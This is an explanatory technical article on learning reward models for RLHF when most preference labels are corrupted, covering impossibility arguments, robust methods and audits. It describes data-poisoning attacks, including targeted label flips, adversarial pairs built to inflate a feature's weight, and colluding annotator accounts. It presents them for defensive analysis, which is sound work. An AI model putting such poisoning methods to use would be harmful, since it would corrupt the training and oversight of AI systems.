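# Learning a reward model when most of the preference data is corrupted

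## Preference data, reward models and the ways the data can be corrupted

A reward model is a function that takes a response from an AI system, or some other behaviour, and returns a number for how good it is. Developers learn this function from comparisons, in which an annotator, human or AI, looked at two responses and marked the better one. The developer then uses the reward model in place of the annotators to train a language model to produce responses that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Errors in the comparisons pass into the reward model, and then into the language model trained with it.

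Most methods for handling such errors rely on the bad comparisons being a minority. When half or more may be wrong, perhaps because someone corrupted them on purpose, no method can be sure of finding the right reward model from the comparisons alone. Learning theory, mostly through work on estimating means and fitting linear regressions, offers a weaker but still useful goal, which is to produce a short list of candidate answers that includes at least one good one. A small amount of trusted data can then be used to choose among them.

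### From comparisons to a score

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard recipe. Every response has a hidden strength p > 0, and an annotator prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the reward, gives the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

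The logistic function σ turns any number, here the difference between two rewards, into a probability. The probability is one half when the rewards are equal and close to 0 or 1 when they are far apart. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the differences, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale.

Training means choosing r so that the observed choices are as probable as possible, which amounts to making the following loss small on average over the data:

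loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

In practice, r is a language model with a small linear layer on top that outputs one number. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on comparisons from about 33,000 prompts.

A whole neural network is hard to analyze theoretically, so *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes a linear reward, r(A) = θ·φ(A). Here φ(A) is a list of d numbers, the features, that describe the response together with its prompt, and θ is a list of d weights to be learned. The features come from a language model with its last layer removed, and they stay fixed. Keeping them fixed is a simplification, since OpenAI let the features of InstructGPT's reward model change during training too.

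With a linear reward the gap between two responses is θ·(φ(A) − φ(B)). Call the feature difference x, and let the label y be +1 if the annotator chose A and −1 if the annotator chose B. Because 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z), one formula covers both cases:

P(y given x) = σ(y θ·x), with loss log(1 + e^(−y θ·x)).

This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, which is why theorems about regression are relevant to reward models. Zhu and colleagues proved that, with n clean comparisons, the error in θ shrinks roughly like √(d/n), measured along the directions in which the compared responses differ. If no pair differs in politeness, for example, the data can't determine the weight on politeness.

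Suppose, for example, that there are two features, directness and politeness, and the true weights are θ = (0.8, 0.5). (Real features number in the thousands and don't have simple names.) Response A has features (3, 1) and response B has (1, 2). Their rewards are 2.9 and 1.8, the feature difference is x = (2, −1), and θ·x = 1.1. An honest annotator therefore picks A with probability σ(1.1) ≈ 0.75. The loss is 0.29 if the label is A and 1.39 if it is B.

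So an honest annotator picks the worse response a quarter of the time, and a B label alone doesn't indicate corruption. During training, each record changes θ in proportion to y σ(−y θ·x) x. At the true weights, this is 0.25x for an A label and −0.75x for a B label. One B label cancels three A labels, and honest annotators give three A labels for every B, so the weights stay where they are. Corruption upsets this balance by an amount that depends on the type of corruption.

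### Four kinds of corruption

The mildest kind of corruption is the coin-flip label, which a bot or a bored annotator produces by clicking at random. If 60% of the labels on the example pair are coin flips, A still wins with probability 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60. The reward gap that best fits the data drops from 1.1 to about 0.4 but keeps the right sign, so the learner can still tell which response is better.

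A reversed label is the opposite of what an honest annotator would have given. With 60% of labels reversed, A wins with probability 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45, the fitted gap becomes −0.2, and more data only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Reversing a given share of labels at random does as much damage as replacing twice that share with coin flips, so a statement that "30% of the labels are corrupted" also needs to specify the type of corruption. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed random labels in a public Anthropic dataset of comparisons at rates from 0% to 50%. At 50%, which is equivalent to replacing every label with a coin flip, the reward models were no better than chance.

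The effect of reversing labels also depends on which ones are reversed. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs where the two responses were closest in reward, the signal nearly vanished, but reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Labels can also be reversed without a dishonest annotator. In the same work, 50 people compared AI responses, and on some trials the next screen showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of 200 such swaps, which suggests that a fault in the annotation software could reverse labels for some time without annotators complaining.

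*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) models bad labels by adding a separate shift δ to each record's reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the probability that A is preferred becomes σ(r(A) − r(B) + δ). In the example, a shift of −2.2 turns the gap of 1.1 into −1.1, which amounts to reversing the preference. The shifts may be arbitrary and deliberate, but only a few records can have a nonzero shift.

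Coin flips and reversals corrupt only the label, but in an adversarial record the attacker controls the responses as well. Someone who wants politeness to count for too much can write pairs of responses that differ only in politeness, x = (0, 1), and always mark the politer one as better. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who inspects the dataset and then rewrites up to a fixed share of its records, including features and labels. This attacker is stronger than one who can only add records, which leaves the honest records a fair sample, because overwriting also lets the attacker choose which honest records disappear.

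An attacker with more control over each record does not always need to corrupt fewer records. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that misleading RLHF by injecting records may require a large poisoned set. It also cites an attack that steers training towards a chosen target by flipping a small, carefully selected set of labels.

Finally, whole annotators may be corrupted, in which case each annotator's comparisons form a batch that is either all honest or all corrupted. In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2021) analyse a pool of workers in which the majority may be adversarial and may collude, while each of the rest errs on any question with some probability below one half. The usual remedy is to ask several workers the same question and take the majority vote, but this makes matters worse when most workers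 are adversarial, because the adversaries win the vote.

The proportion of annotators who are honest can be quite different from the proportion of comparisons they supply. If 60 honest annotators supply 100 comparisons each and 40 corrupted ones supply 300 each, honest annotators make up 60% of the group but supply only a third of the comparisons.

### The honest fraction

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives the definition that the rest of the theory uses. Of n data points, αn are independent draws from the distribution of interest, and the remaining (1 − α)n can be anything. For comparisons, an honest record is a pair from the ordinary supply of prompts and responses, with a label that follows the Bradley–Terry model for the reward to be learned. The number α is the fraction of records that are honest, unless the text says that it is the fraction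 of annotators.

"Honest" is a technical term here, because sincere answers can still count as corrupted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the assumptions behind Bradley–Terry that a single scalar reward determines preferences and that it makes no difference which annotator is asked, and says these assumptions often fail in practice. If two sincere groups of annotators want different things, the second group's data are corrupted for anyone trying to learn the first group's reward. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding an opinion. In two RLHF datasets, they found that the resulting inconsistency is biased in particular directions, which makes it worse than random noise.

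Because nothing is assumed about the other records, an adversary may know the learning algorithm, read the honest records first and coordinate every corrupted one. The adversary can also avoid submitting junk, which would be easy to spot. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and the honest fraction is α = 0.3. The other 7,000 could include 3,000 that follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly for a second set of weights, 3,000 that follow it for a third set, and 1,000 coin flips. The data then contain three equally large and equally coherent groups, and nothing in them shows which group is honest. This is essentially why no single answer is safe when α is one half or less. A subtler adversary could copy honest behaviour on every topic but one. A guarantee has to cover all of these cases, as well as the case where the other 7,000 records are merely sloppy.

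Most work on corrupted preference data assumes much less corruption. Bukharin and colleagues require the number of bad labels to grow more slowly than the dataset, so that α approaches 1. Their bound on the squared error contains a term proportional to s/n, where s is the number of bad labels and n is the total number of labels. If half the labels are bad, that term does not shrink as the dataset grows.

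### How a majority could become corrupted

Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* relays an *Inc.* magazine investigation that reported spam in work Scale AI, a data-annotation company, did for Google in 2023 and 2024. Contributors reportedly submitted gibberish and AI-written text, some came back through a VPN after being caught, and a former manager recalled 800 spammers joining one team. Scale AI disputes the story and says its safeguards removed spam before delivery. The report does not give the share of the data that was bad. Most workers were unreliable in a much smaller project outside preference data. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which studied how people and language models read the word "they", had to exclude 23 of its 41 crowdworkers, mainly for inattention.

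Collusion by a majority of preference annotators is hypothetical. However, AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for AI-training work, so one person could in principle control many annotator accounts.

Using a single AI judge to label an entire pool is common practice. GPT-4, rather than humans, scored the responses in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 instructions with four responses each (*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, 2025). Any bias in such a judge affects the whole dataset. Argilla, a maker of data-annotation tools, found UltraFeedback responses that had the top score of 10 alongside a harshly critical written review, and had narrowed the fault down to about 2,000 examples when it reported the problem. It then rebuilt the comparisons from GPT-4's separate ratings of each aspect of a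 response, and the preferred response changed in about half of all cases. This shows how much the labels depend on the scoring method, but does not establish that half the original labels were wrong.

Human annotators may end up in the same situation without anyone planning it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers use language models to produce text. If they also use the same model to make their comparisons, labels that appear to come from many separate annotators will come from that one model.

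Errors that most people share are well documented for single factual questions. Zeng and Shen cite a survey in which more than 60% of respondents agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is Harrisburg). A shared error that dominates a whole preference dataset is still hypothetical for now. It seems most likely where judging a response takes expertise that most annotators lack.

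### Trusted data and two notions of success

A trusted comparison is one known to come from the reward to be learned, possibly with the ordinary random error of an honest annotator. Someone reliable has to make or check each one, so the aim is to need very few.

Under the first notion of success, the algorithm only has to use the untrusted data to produce a small number of candidate reward models, at least one of which is close to the truth. It does not have to identify which one. Charikar and colleagues call this list-decodable learning.

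The second requires the learner to produce a list of candidate reward models and then select one. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model, in which the learner uses the large untrusted dataset to narrow the possibilities and a few trusted points to choose among them.

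## Why no single answer is safe once half the data is corrupted

Neither list-decodable nor semi-verified learning is designed to learn one reliable reward model from untrusted data alone. An adversary who controls half the records can fill them with data that would be honest if a different reward were the true one, so the learner cannot tell which half to trust.

### Two situations with identical data

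The earlier example used weights θ = (0.8, 0.5) for directness and politeness. A rival set, θ′ = (0.2, 1.5), gives politeness much more weight. On the example pair, where x = (2, −1), θ scores A higher by 1.1 and θ′ scores B higher by the same amount. The following two situations both have α = 1/2.

1. The true weights are θ. Honest annotators label half the records according to θ. The adversary draws pairs from the same supply of prompts and responses and labels them according to θ′.
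2. The true weights are θ′. Honest annotators follow θ′ and the adversary follows θ.

The records have the same distribution in both situations, so any algorithm has the same chance of returning a given answer in both. But θ and θ′ are about 1.17 apart, so no answer is within 0.58 of both. If an algorithm gets within 0.58 of the truth with probability p in the first situation, it does so with probability at most 1 − p in the second. It therefore fails at least half the time in at least one situation.

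More data does not help, because both situations produce the same distribution, and more data only gives a more precise estimate of it. Averaging the two sets of weights doesn't help much either, because the midpoint (0.5, 1.0) gives both items in the example pair the same score, although each set of weights scores one item clearly higher than the other.

If the honest fraction is α = 1/k, the adversary can supply k − 1 groups of records, each as large as the honest group and each following a different reward. When the k rewards are far apart, a single answer can be close to only one of them, so if each is equally likely to be the true one, the learner succeeds at most one time in k. In general, the data can hold ⌊1/α⌋ such groups, including the honest one, as in the earlier example with three groups at α = 0.3.

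### The classical breakdown point

Statisticians had arrived at one half much earlier, using a different measure of failure. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that someone must alter to push the estimate arbitrarily far away. A single bad value can do this to a mean, but for a median, half the values must be bad.

An estimator of a location, such as the centre of a set of numbers, is translation equivariant if adding c to every data point adds c to the estimate. No translation equivariant estimator of location has a higher breakdown point than the median, which reaches the maximum of ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n for n data points. *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) derives this limit from a general theorem about symmetries.

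*Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* gives the idea behind the proof. Suppose an adversary splits the data into two halves, then either adds c to every point in the first half or subtracts c from every point in the second. The second altered dataset is the first shifted down by c, so an equivariant estimator's answers on the two differ by exactly c. At least one of those answers is therefore c/2 or more from the original estimate, and the adversary can make c as large as they like.

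For linear regression, the theorem limits the corrupted share of the data to (1 − Δ)/2, where Δ is the largest share of data points whose features lie on one plane through the origin. Suppose 40% of the data points have a politeness value of zero. Those points provide no information about the weight on politeness, so an adversary can move the estimate of that weight to any value by corrupting half of the other 60%, or 30% of the data. Later theory often assumes anti-concentration, a condition that rules out having so many points on one plane.

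The theorem requires the estimator to be equivariant. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns zero has a breakdown point of 1, because corrupting the data can't change its output. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) therefore applies the common-sense rule that nobody can learn from the good data when more than half is bad only to equivariant estimators. It adds that the definition of the breakdown point needs adapting when the parameter has a bounded range.

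The comparisons used to train reward models lack the symmetry that the proof uses, because a label has only two values and can't be shifted by c. Davies and Gather found that in logistic regression the natural operation is to swap the two labels, which turns θ into −θ. Swapping them again restores θ, so repeating the swap never drives the estimate to infinity. They also constructed a sensible estimator, with a small penalty on large values of θ·x, whose weights stay bounded as long as k + 1 of the original records remain, where k is the number of features.

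The classical measure depends only on whether the weights stay finite, and by that standard a reward model can withstand almost total corruption. But the vector −θ is as long as θ and ranks every pair backwards. The classical theorem therefore does not carry over to comparisons, while the argument from two situations does, because it does not rely on shifting anything.

### Why comparisons are a harder case

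Suppose half the labels follow θ and the adversary produces the other half by following −θ. On a pair with reward gap z, the share of labels favouring A is

½ σ(z) + ½ σ(−z) = ½.

When half the labels come from θ and half from −θ, every pair looks like a tie. The same is true for any other reward weights θ′, so the data can't distinguish this mixture from an equal mixture of θ′ and −θ′, or from a pool of people who all flip coins. Every reward fits equally well, so the data no longer narrow the truth down to two rewards, or to 1/α of them.

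Regression with numerical answers doesn't have this problem, because half the answers would cluster around θ·x and half around −θ·x, and a learner could see both lines. A learner can't see these lines in labels that take only two values, so it needs further information, such as which annotator supplied which label.

Comparisons are also vulnerable when less than half the labels are corrupted, because honest annotators make random errors while an adversary can give the wrong answer every time. On the example pair, honest annotators choose A 75% of the time. An adversary who always answers B needs only a third of the labels to produce a tie, since ⅔ × 0.75 = 0.5. In general, if honest annotators pick the better response with probability p, the adversary needs a share of 1 − 1/(2p) to produce a tie. That is 44% when p = 0.9 but only 17% when p = 0.6. So although no method is safe beyond one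 half, an honest majority does not guarantee the right ranking of closely matched responses either.

The table gives the share of labels favouring A, the better response, on the example pair.

| Share of labels corrupted | Corrupted labels are coin flips | Corrupted labels are reversed | Corrupted labels always favour B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 20% | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| 40% | 65% | 55% | 45% |
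| 50% | 62.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 55% | 35% | 15% |

### Learning whom to trust

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, ran into the symmetry while building a method called TriTrust-PBRL (PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning). It learns one reward R for everybody and a separate trust value α_k for each annotator k:

P(annotator k prefers A to B) = σ(α_k ΔR), where ΔR = R(A) − R(B).

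The parameter α_k, which is unrelated to the honest fraction α, measures how much an annotator agrees with the reward. A positive value means the annotator tends to agree, a value near zero means the answers are close to random, and a negative value means the annotator consistently prefers the worse option. When α_k is negative, the method inverts the labels and learns from them, so an annotator who consistently lies is as useful as an honest one.

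The probabilities depend only on the product α_k ΔR, so replacing R with −R and every α_k with −α_k leaves them unchanged. This means that treating the first group of annotators as reliable and inverting the second group's preferences fits the data exactly as well as doing the opposite.

Hosseini and colleagues proved that the data determine reward differences except for this sign, provided that the scale of the trust values is fixed and the annotators' comparisons overlap enough. Knowing who gave each label therefore reduces an unlimited set of possible rewards to two. The proof relies on the strong assumption that every annotator follows the same reward, follows its exact reverse or answers at random. It does not cover an adversary with some unrelated goal.

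The method starts with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in all annotators, so its first step is close to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, and the majority determines the sign. Annotators who agree with that sign then gain trust, which reinforces it.

To test this, Hosseini and colleagues simulated four annotators, who each labelled a separate set of 256 pairs, and repeated training with 200 random seeds. They counted a run as correct if the learned reward's correlation with the true reward was above 0.5. All runs were correct with three reliable annotators and one adversarial annotator, but none were correct with one reliable annotator and three adversarial ones.

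A version that started from large random rewards scored 36% with the reliable majority and 62.5% with the adversarial one. Starting this way is still not a remedy for an adversarial majority, because the random rewards set a direction before the model has learned from any labels, so the result depends largely on luck.

They then tried all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and adversarial annotators in a group of ten. The method was correct in about 99% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones, and close to chance when the numbers were equal. When there were more adversarial annotators than reliable ones, it learned the reversed reward. In a separate simulated walking task, extra comparisons did not improve results as they usually do when adversarial annotators dominated.

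Annotators who answered at random hardly moved the threshold, although a large number of them could make it less sharp when reliable annotators and adversaries were nearly equal in number. In a group of three reliable annotators, one adversary and six people answering at random, only 30% are honest, but the group still falls on the side of the threshold where the method usually succeeds.

### Coin flips cost data but leave the answer intact

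The symmetry argument works only if the corrupted records support a rival reward, and random labels don't support any. If 80% of labels are coin flips, half of those will on average match what an honest annotator would have said. Together with the honest 20%, that makes 60% of all labels match the honest answer. This signal is weak, but it favors the true reward, and enough data will reveal it.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) calculates how much data that takes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the paper's correction also applies to reward models. The paper assumes each label is reversed at random with a known probability ε below one half. Replacing 80% of labels with coin flips amounts to ε = 0.4.

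Write L(A, B) for the usual loss when the label says that A beat B. The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) L(A, B) − ε L(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε).

The second term subtracts the expected contribution of reversed labels. Averaged over the random reversals, the L(B, A) terms cancel and the L(A, B) terms add up to exactly the loss on the clean label. The divisor 1 − 2ε is the share of correct labels minus the share of wrong ones, (1 − ε) − ε, so it measures how much signal remains.

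Dividing by a small number also magnifies the noise. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the error is at most of order

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n).

At ε = 0.4 the first factor is 5. Error shrinks as 1/√n, so the learner needs 5² = 25 times as many comparisons to offset it. When corruption consists only of coin flips, 1 − 2ε equals the honest fraction α, so the multiple is 1/α², which is 4 when half the labels are coin flips and 100 when 90% are. The multiple grows quickly as α falls, but it doesn't jump at α = 1/2.

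A developer who knew that 80% of labels were reversed could invert every label, leaving only 20% wrong. But the developer can't learn this from the comparisons alone, because 80% reversed labels under θ look exactly like 20% reversed labels under −θ.

Davies and Gather mention a similar exception in regression. Even when 99% of the data is noise, it may be possible to find a few points that lie very close to a straight line. This works because the noise has no pattern. An adversary who controlled the same 99% could arrange it into 99 other lines, each with as many points as the real one.

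### A single classifier under heavy contamination

*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) looks at first like a counterexample, because its algorithm returns a single classifier even when an adversary has supplied far more than half the data. For preference comparisons, that classifier would pick A when θ·x is positive and B otherwise.

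In their setting the adversary sees the clean records and can add others, but cannot remove any. The whole dataset is at most Q times as large as the clean part, so Q = 5 corresponds to an honest fraction of 0.2. The guarantee is

error on clean data ≤ Q · opt_total + ε.

Here ε is a small tolerance, not a reversal rate, and opt_total is the error rate of the best available classifier on the entire dataset, including the adversary's records.

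The factor Q comes from a worst-case count. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, 2,000 of them clean, and the best classifier gets 2% of all records wrong, or 200. If all 200 mistakes fall on clean records, the error rate there is 10%, which is 5 times the overall rate. So the guarantee is useful when a single classifier fits almost all the data, including the adversary's records.

The bound guarantees nothing when the adversary's labels consistently follow a different rule. Suppose honest annotators never err and the other 80% of labels are reversed. The classifier that best fits the whole dataset then reverses every true preference and disagrees only with the honest 20% of labels, so opt_total = 0.2. With Q = 5, the bound is 1, which allows a classifier that gets every honest comparison wrong. The result therefore doesn't contradict the limit at one-half corruption.

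Klivans and colleagues also proved that no learner of this kind can guarantee an error below half of Q · opt_total, because it has no way to identify the clean records. The half comes from the two-situation argument. Suppose θ and θ′ disagree on 10% of pairs and each accounts for half the records, with no random error. Then Q = 2 and opt_total = 0.05, so the upper bound, Q · opt_total, is 10%. Any classifier must disagree with θ or θ′ on at least 5% of pairs, which is half that bound.

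Ordinary annotator noise weakens the guarantee further. If even the best classifier disagrees with a quarter of the labels, opt_total is 0.25 and the bound at Q = 2 is 0.5, no better than guessing. The learner also needs clean unlabelled examples from a known, well-behaved distribution. For a single linear classifier, the running time is d raised to a power that grows roughly as Q²/ε⁴, so the result is about what is possible in principle.

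### What current preference methods assume

Several robust methods rely on the usual assumption that only a minority of records are corrupted. They decide which records to discount by checking them against a reward model fitted to the same data, which is reasonable only while honest records dominate the fit.

Mandal and colleagues' trimming algorithm takes the corrupted share ε as an input, keeps the fraction 1 − ε of records to which the current reward model assigns the highest probability, refits the model and repeats. The guaranteed performance of the resulting policy gets worse as ε grows, almost in proportion to ε if the data cover all the features evenly, and roughly as √ε under a weaker condition. If 70% of the records consistently followed an adversary's reward, the model would assign low probability to the uncorrupted records, and trimming would discard them.

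Bukharin and colleagues keep every record but limit its influence. Their method, R³M, estimates a shift δ for each record along with the reward, and penalizes each unit of shift by λ so that most shifts stay at zero. When a label strongly conflicts with the current model, the shift offsets the conflict, so no record's influence on the reward model exceeds λ. This protects against a few extreme labels, but a large group of moderate ones can still outweigh the rest.

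The October 2026 paper *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* describes a defense that does not use the fitted model to judge labels. In the log-linear models it studies, reversing a label changes that record's effect on training by an amount that depends on how different the two responses are, not on the current model weights. The defender can therefore compute in advance which records would do the most damage if reversed. Trim-K removes the K most influential records, and a softer version reduces their weight.

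The defender has to supply K, an upper limit on the number of reversed labels. The guarantee no longer holds if K is too low, but setting it too high discards good data. At K = n/2 there is no protection, because the attacker could have reversed all n/2 remaining records.

The main tests reversed 30% of 160,000 comparisons, which the paper calls a "severe stress test". When the reversals fell on the most influential records, Trim-K cut the divergence between the resulting model and a cleanly trained one from 0.155 to 0.018. It added little against a more targeted attack, lowering the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118 when combined with a penalty on large weight changes.

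Having some clean labels does not automatically remove the assumption. *CleanRM* (2026) trains a reward model on noisy feedback plus a small clean set, and its theory allows different error rates for the two possible labels. Its proof that it recovers those rates still requires the two estimates to add up to less than 1, so if the rates are equal, each must be below one half.

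## Measuring how much of the data is corrupted

Algorithms that tolerate a corrupted majority need the honest fraction α, or at least a lower bound on it, as an input. *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues, 2024) points out that an adversary's groups can look just like the honest one, so a developer can't get either value from the untrusted comparisons. The developer needs outside evidence, and the most direct source is an audit.

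### Auditing a random sample

The developer draws pairs at random from the finished pool, hides their labels and asks trusted raters to label the pairs again. Suppose the new labels match the old ones on 76 of 200 pairs, or 38%. The standard error is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 200) ≈ 0.034, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31% to 45%. The whole interval is below 50%, so most labels in the pool are wrong.

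Random mistakes by the trusted raters don't change this conclusion, because they pull agreement towards 50%. If the raters are right 90% of the time, 38% agreement means that only about 35% of the pool's labels are correct. The size of the pool hardly affects the width of the interval, but to halve that width, the trusted raters must label four times as many pairs.

The audited sample has to be random. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) used AI auditors to check the test portion of HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset in which Wu reversed labels. The auditors judged 18.4% of randomly chosen items mislabelled, compared with 31.5% of items that a filter had flagged. A developer who audited only flagged items would overestimate the corruption.

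A random sample of comparisons also gives a poor estimate of the share of honest annotators, because some annotators supply far more comparisons than others. To estimate that share, the developer has to sample annotators first and then check several comparisons from each.

### From agreement to an honest fraction

Let h be the rate at which honest labels match the trusted ones, and c the rate at which corrupted labels do. The audit measures

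agreement = αh + (1 − α)c,

which is one equation with three unknowns.

The developer can estimate h, which is usually well below 100%, by having two trusted raters label the same pairs independently. Two honest people who each pick the better response 75% of the time agree on only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way of generating preference data, found nearly 80% agreement among human annotators on 300 prompts. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) cites human agreement of 59–68% for UltraFeedback. For HH-RLHF, Wu cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators, about what two honest people would reach on pairs like the earlier example with no corruption.

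Estimates of the error rate in HH-RLHF vary widely. Wu estimates the dataset's existing noise at 10–15%, compared with 18.4% from the AI audit. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of labels that a model disagreed with, and training on the modified dataset worked better than training on the original. The estimate also depends on the auditor. Song and colleagues used three AI auditors, of which any two agreed on 60–68% of pairs and all three agreed on 48%.

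The match rate c is harder to estimate because it depends on what the adversary does. If honest annotators and trusted raters never err (h = 1), the following pools all produce 60% agreement.

| Honest fraction α | What the corrupted labels do |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | Always reverse the right answer |
| 0.2 | Follow coin flips |
| 0.2 | Give the right answer on half the topics and the wrong one on the rest |
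| 0 | Come from a single AI judge that is wrong on 40% of pairs |

Ordinary training can still find the right reward in the pools with reversals and coin flips, given enough data. In the pool where the adversary lies about half the topics, 80% of the labels on those topics are wrong, and a reward model will learn the wrong preferences on them. Breaking the audit down by topic would expose this adversary, but only if the developer's categories matched the adversary's. It would also make the estimates less precise, since spreading 200 pairs over 20 topics leaves ten pairs per topic and a margin of error of about 30 percentage points for each.

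Corrupted labels can even agree with the trusted raters more often than honest labels do. The attacker described earlier labels pairs that differ only in politeness and always chooses the politer response, which honest annotators would choose only 62% of the time. The attacker's labels therefore all pass the audit, although they distort the weight on politeness.

An audit therefore gives an upper limit on α but no lower limit. Since c can't be negative, α is at most the agreement rate divided by h. For 38% agreement, that limit is 0.38 if h = 1 and 0.51 if h = 0.75, before allowing for sampling error. So most labels can be wrong without most records being corrupted, because honest annotators may have made many of the mistakes.

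A lower limit on α requires an assumption about the adversary. If corrupted labels match the trusted ones no more often than coin flips would, then α ≥ (agreement − ½) / (h − ½). With 60% agreement and h = 1, α is at least 0.2. At 38% agreement, the formula gives a negative number, so it provides no useful lower limit.

### Why training metrics are a poor alarm

Wu's experiments with swapped labels suggest that a developer who skips the audit is unlikely to notice corruption during training. Wu trained two architectures, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels swapped. Wu then scored all the models on the same 8,552 test pairs, whose labels had not been swapped.

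Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model scores the chosen response higher, fell only slightly at first, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%, but it fell by 17.4 with 50%. The reward margin, the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses, shrank much sooner. Based on fitted curves, DeBERTa's margin halves when 16.3% of labels are swapped, and Gemma's when 32.6% are.

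Accuracy can stay stable while the margin shrinks, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. On the example pair, reversing about 23% of labels halves the fitted reward gap, but A still scores higher. Many individual judgements can also change while accuracy stays stable. With 30% of labels swapped, the DeBERTa model ranked about 20% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels.

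The margin would indicate corruption more reliably if developers knew what it should be for clean data. Wu also tested a statistical comparison between a suspect model and a clean one, which detected 10% swapping in 64% of trials and 20% swapping in all of them. Both methods require a model trained on clean data, which a developer with a corrupted dataset does not have.

In practice the test labels would probably come from the same corrupted pool, which makes accuracy even less informative. Suppose a model agrees with 63% of the original test labels, and 30% of all the test labels are then reversed. Its measured accuracy is 0.7 × 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.37 ≈ 55%. If 70% of all labels were reversed instead, the model would learn the reversed reward and again score about 55%, so the developer couldn't use accuracy to tell α = 0.3 from α = 0.7.

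The model's own scores can also be misleading. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had the reward models pick the best from samples of increasing size. A model trained on the original labels scored the picks of the model trained with 50% swapped labels no higher than random ones. But the scores that the model trained on swapped labels gave its own picks kept rising as the samples grew.

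### Annotators with no stable preference

Annotators who answer sincerely but have no settled preference also lower α. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. Its designers favoured borderline prompts on which people were likely to disagree.

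Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of the same person's ratings. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. Judging by their appendix, the effect seems smaller, because the 18.6% appears to be the sum of two separate results. In simulated panels of five, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when all members came from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 (7%) when they all came from the less consistent half.

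The directional bias mentioned earlier matters more for α than the exact percentage does, because the more consistent half of raters rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. However, a rater who distinguishes carefully between prompts on the same theme can look inconsistent on this measure, since those prompts differ in severity.

Asking the same question twice avoids that problem. In another dataset, PRISM, one annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These are all ratings rather than comparisons, so none of the percentages can be used as the corrupted share of a preference dataset. Repeating questions also works for comparisons, though.

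Repeating questions can also distinguish some of the pools that look the same in an audit. Someone flipping coins gives the same answer twice half the time, while someone who always reverses the right answer gives the same answer every time. In the table above, first and second answers would agree 60% of the time in the pool with 80% coin flips and 100% of the time in the pool with 40% reversals.

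Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items to check annotators' consistency would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They warn that consistent labels aren't necessarily valid. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will label consistently, as will a careful adversary.

### Golden questions

Golden questions are items with known answers that a developer hides among the ordinary tasks. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who pays attention with some probability and otherwise flips a coin. If attentive annotators always get the golden questions right, a score of 90% means the annotator was attentive 80% of the time, because coin flips on the other 20% are right half the time.

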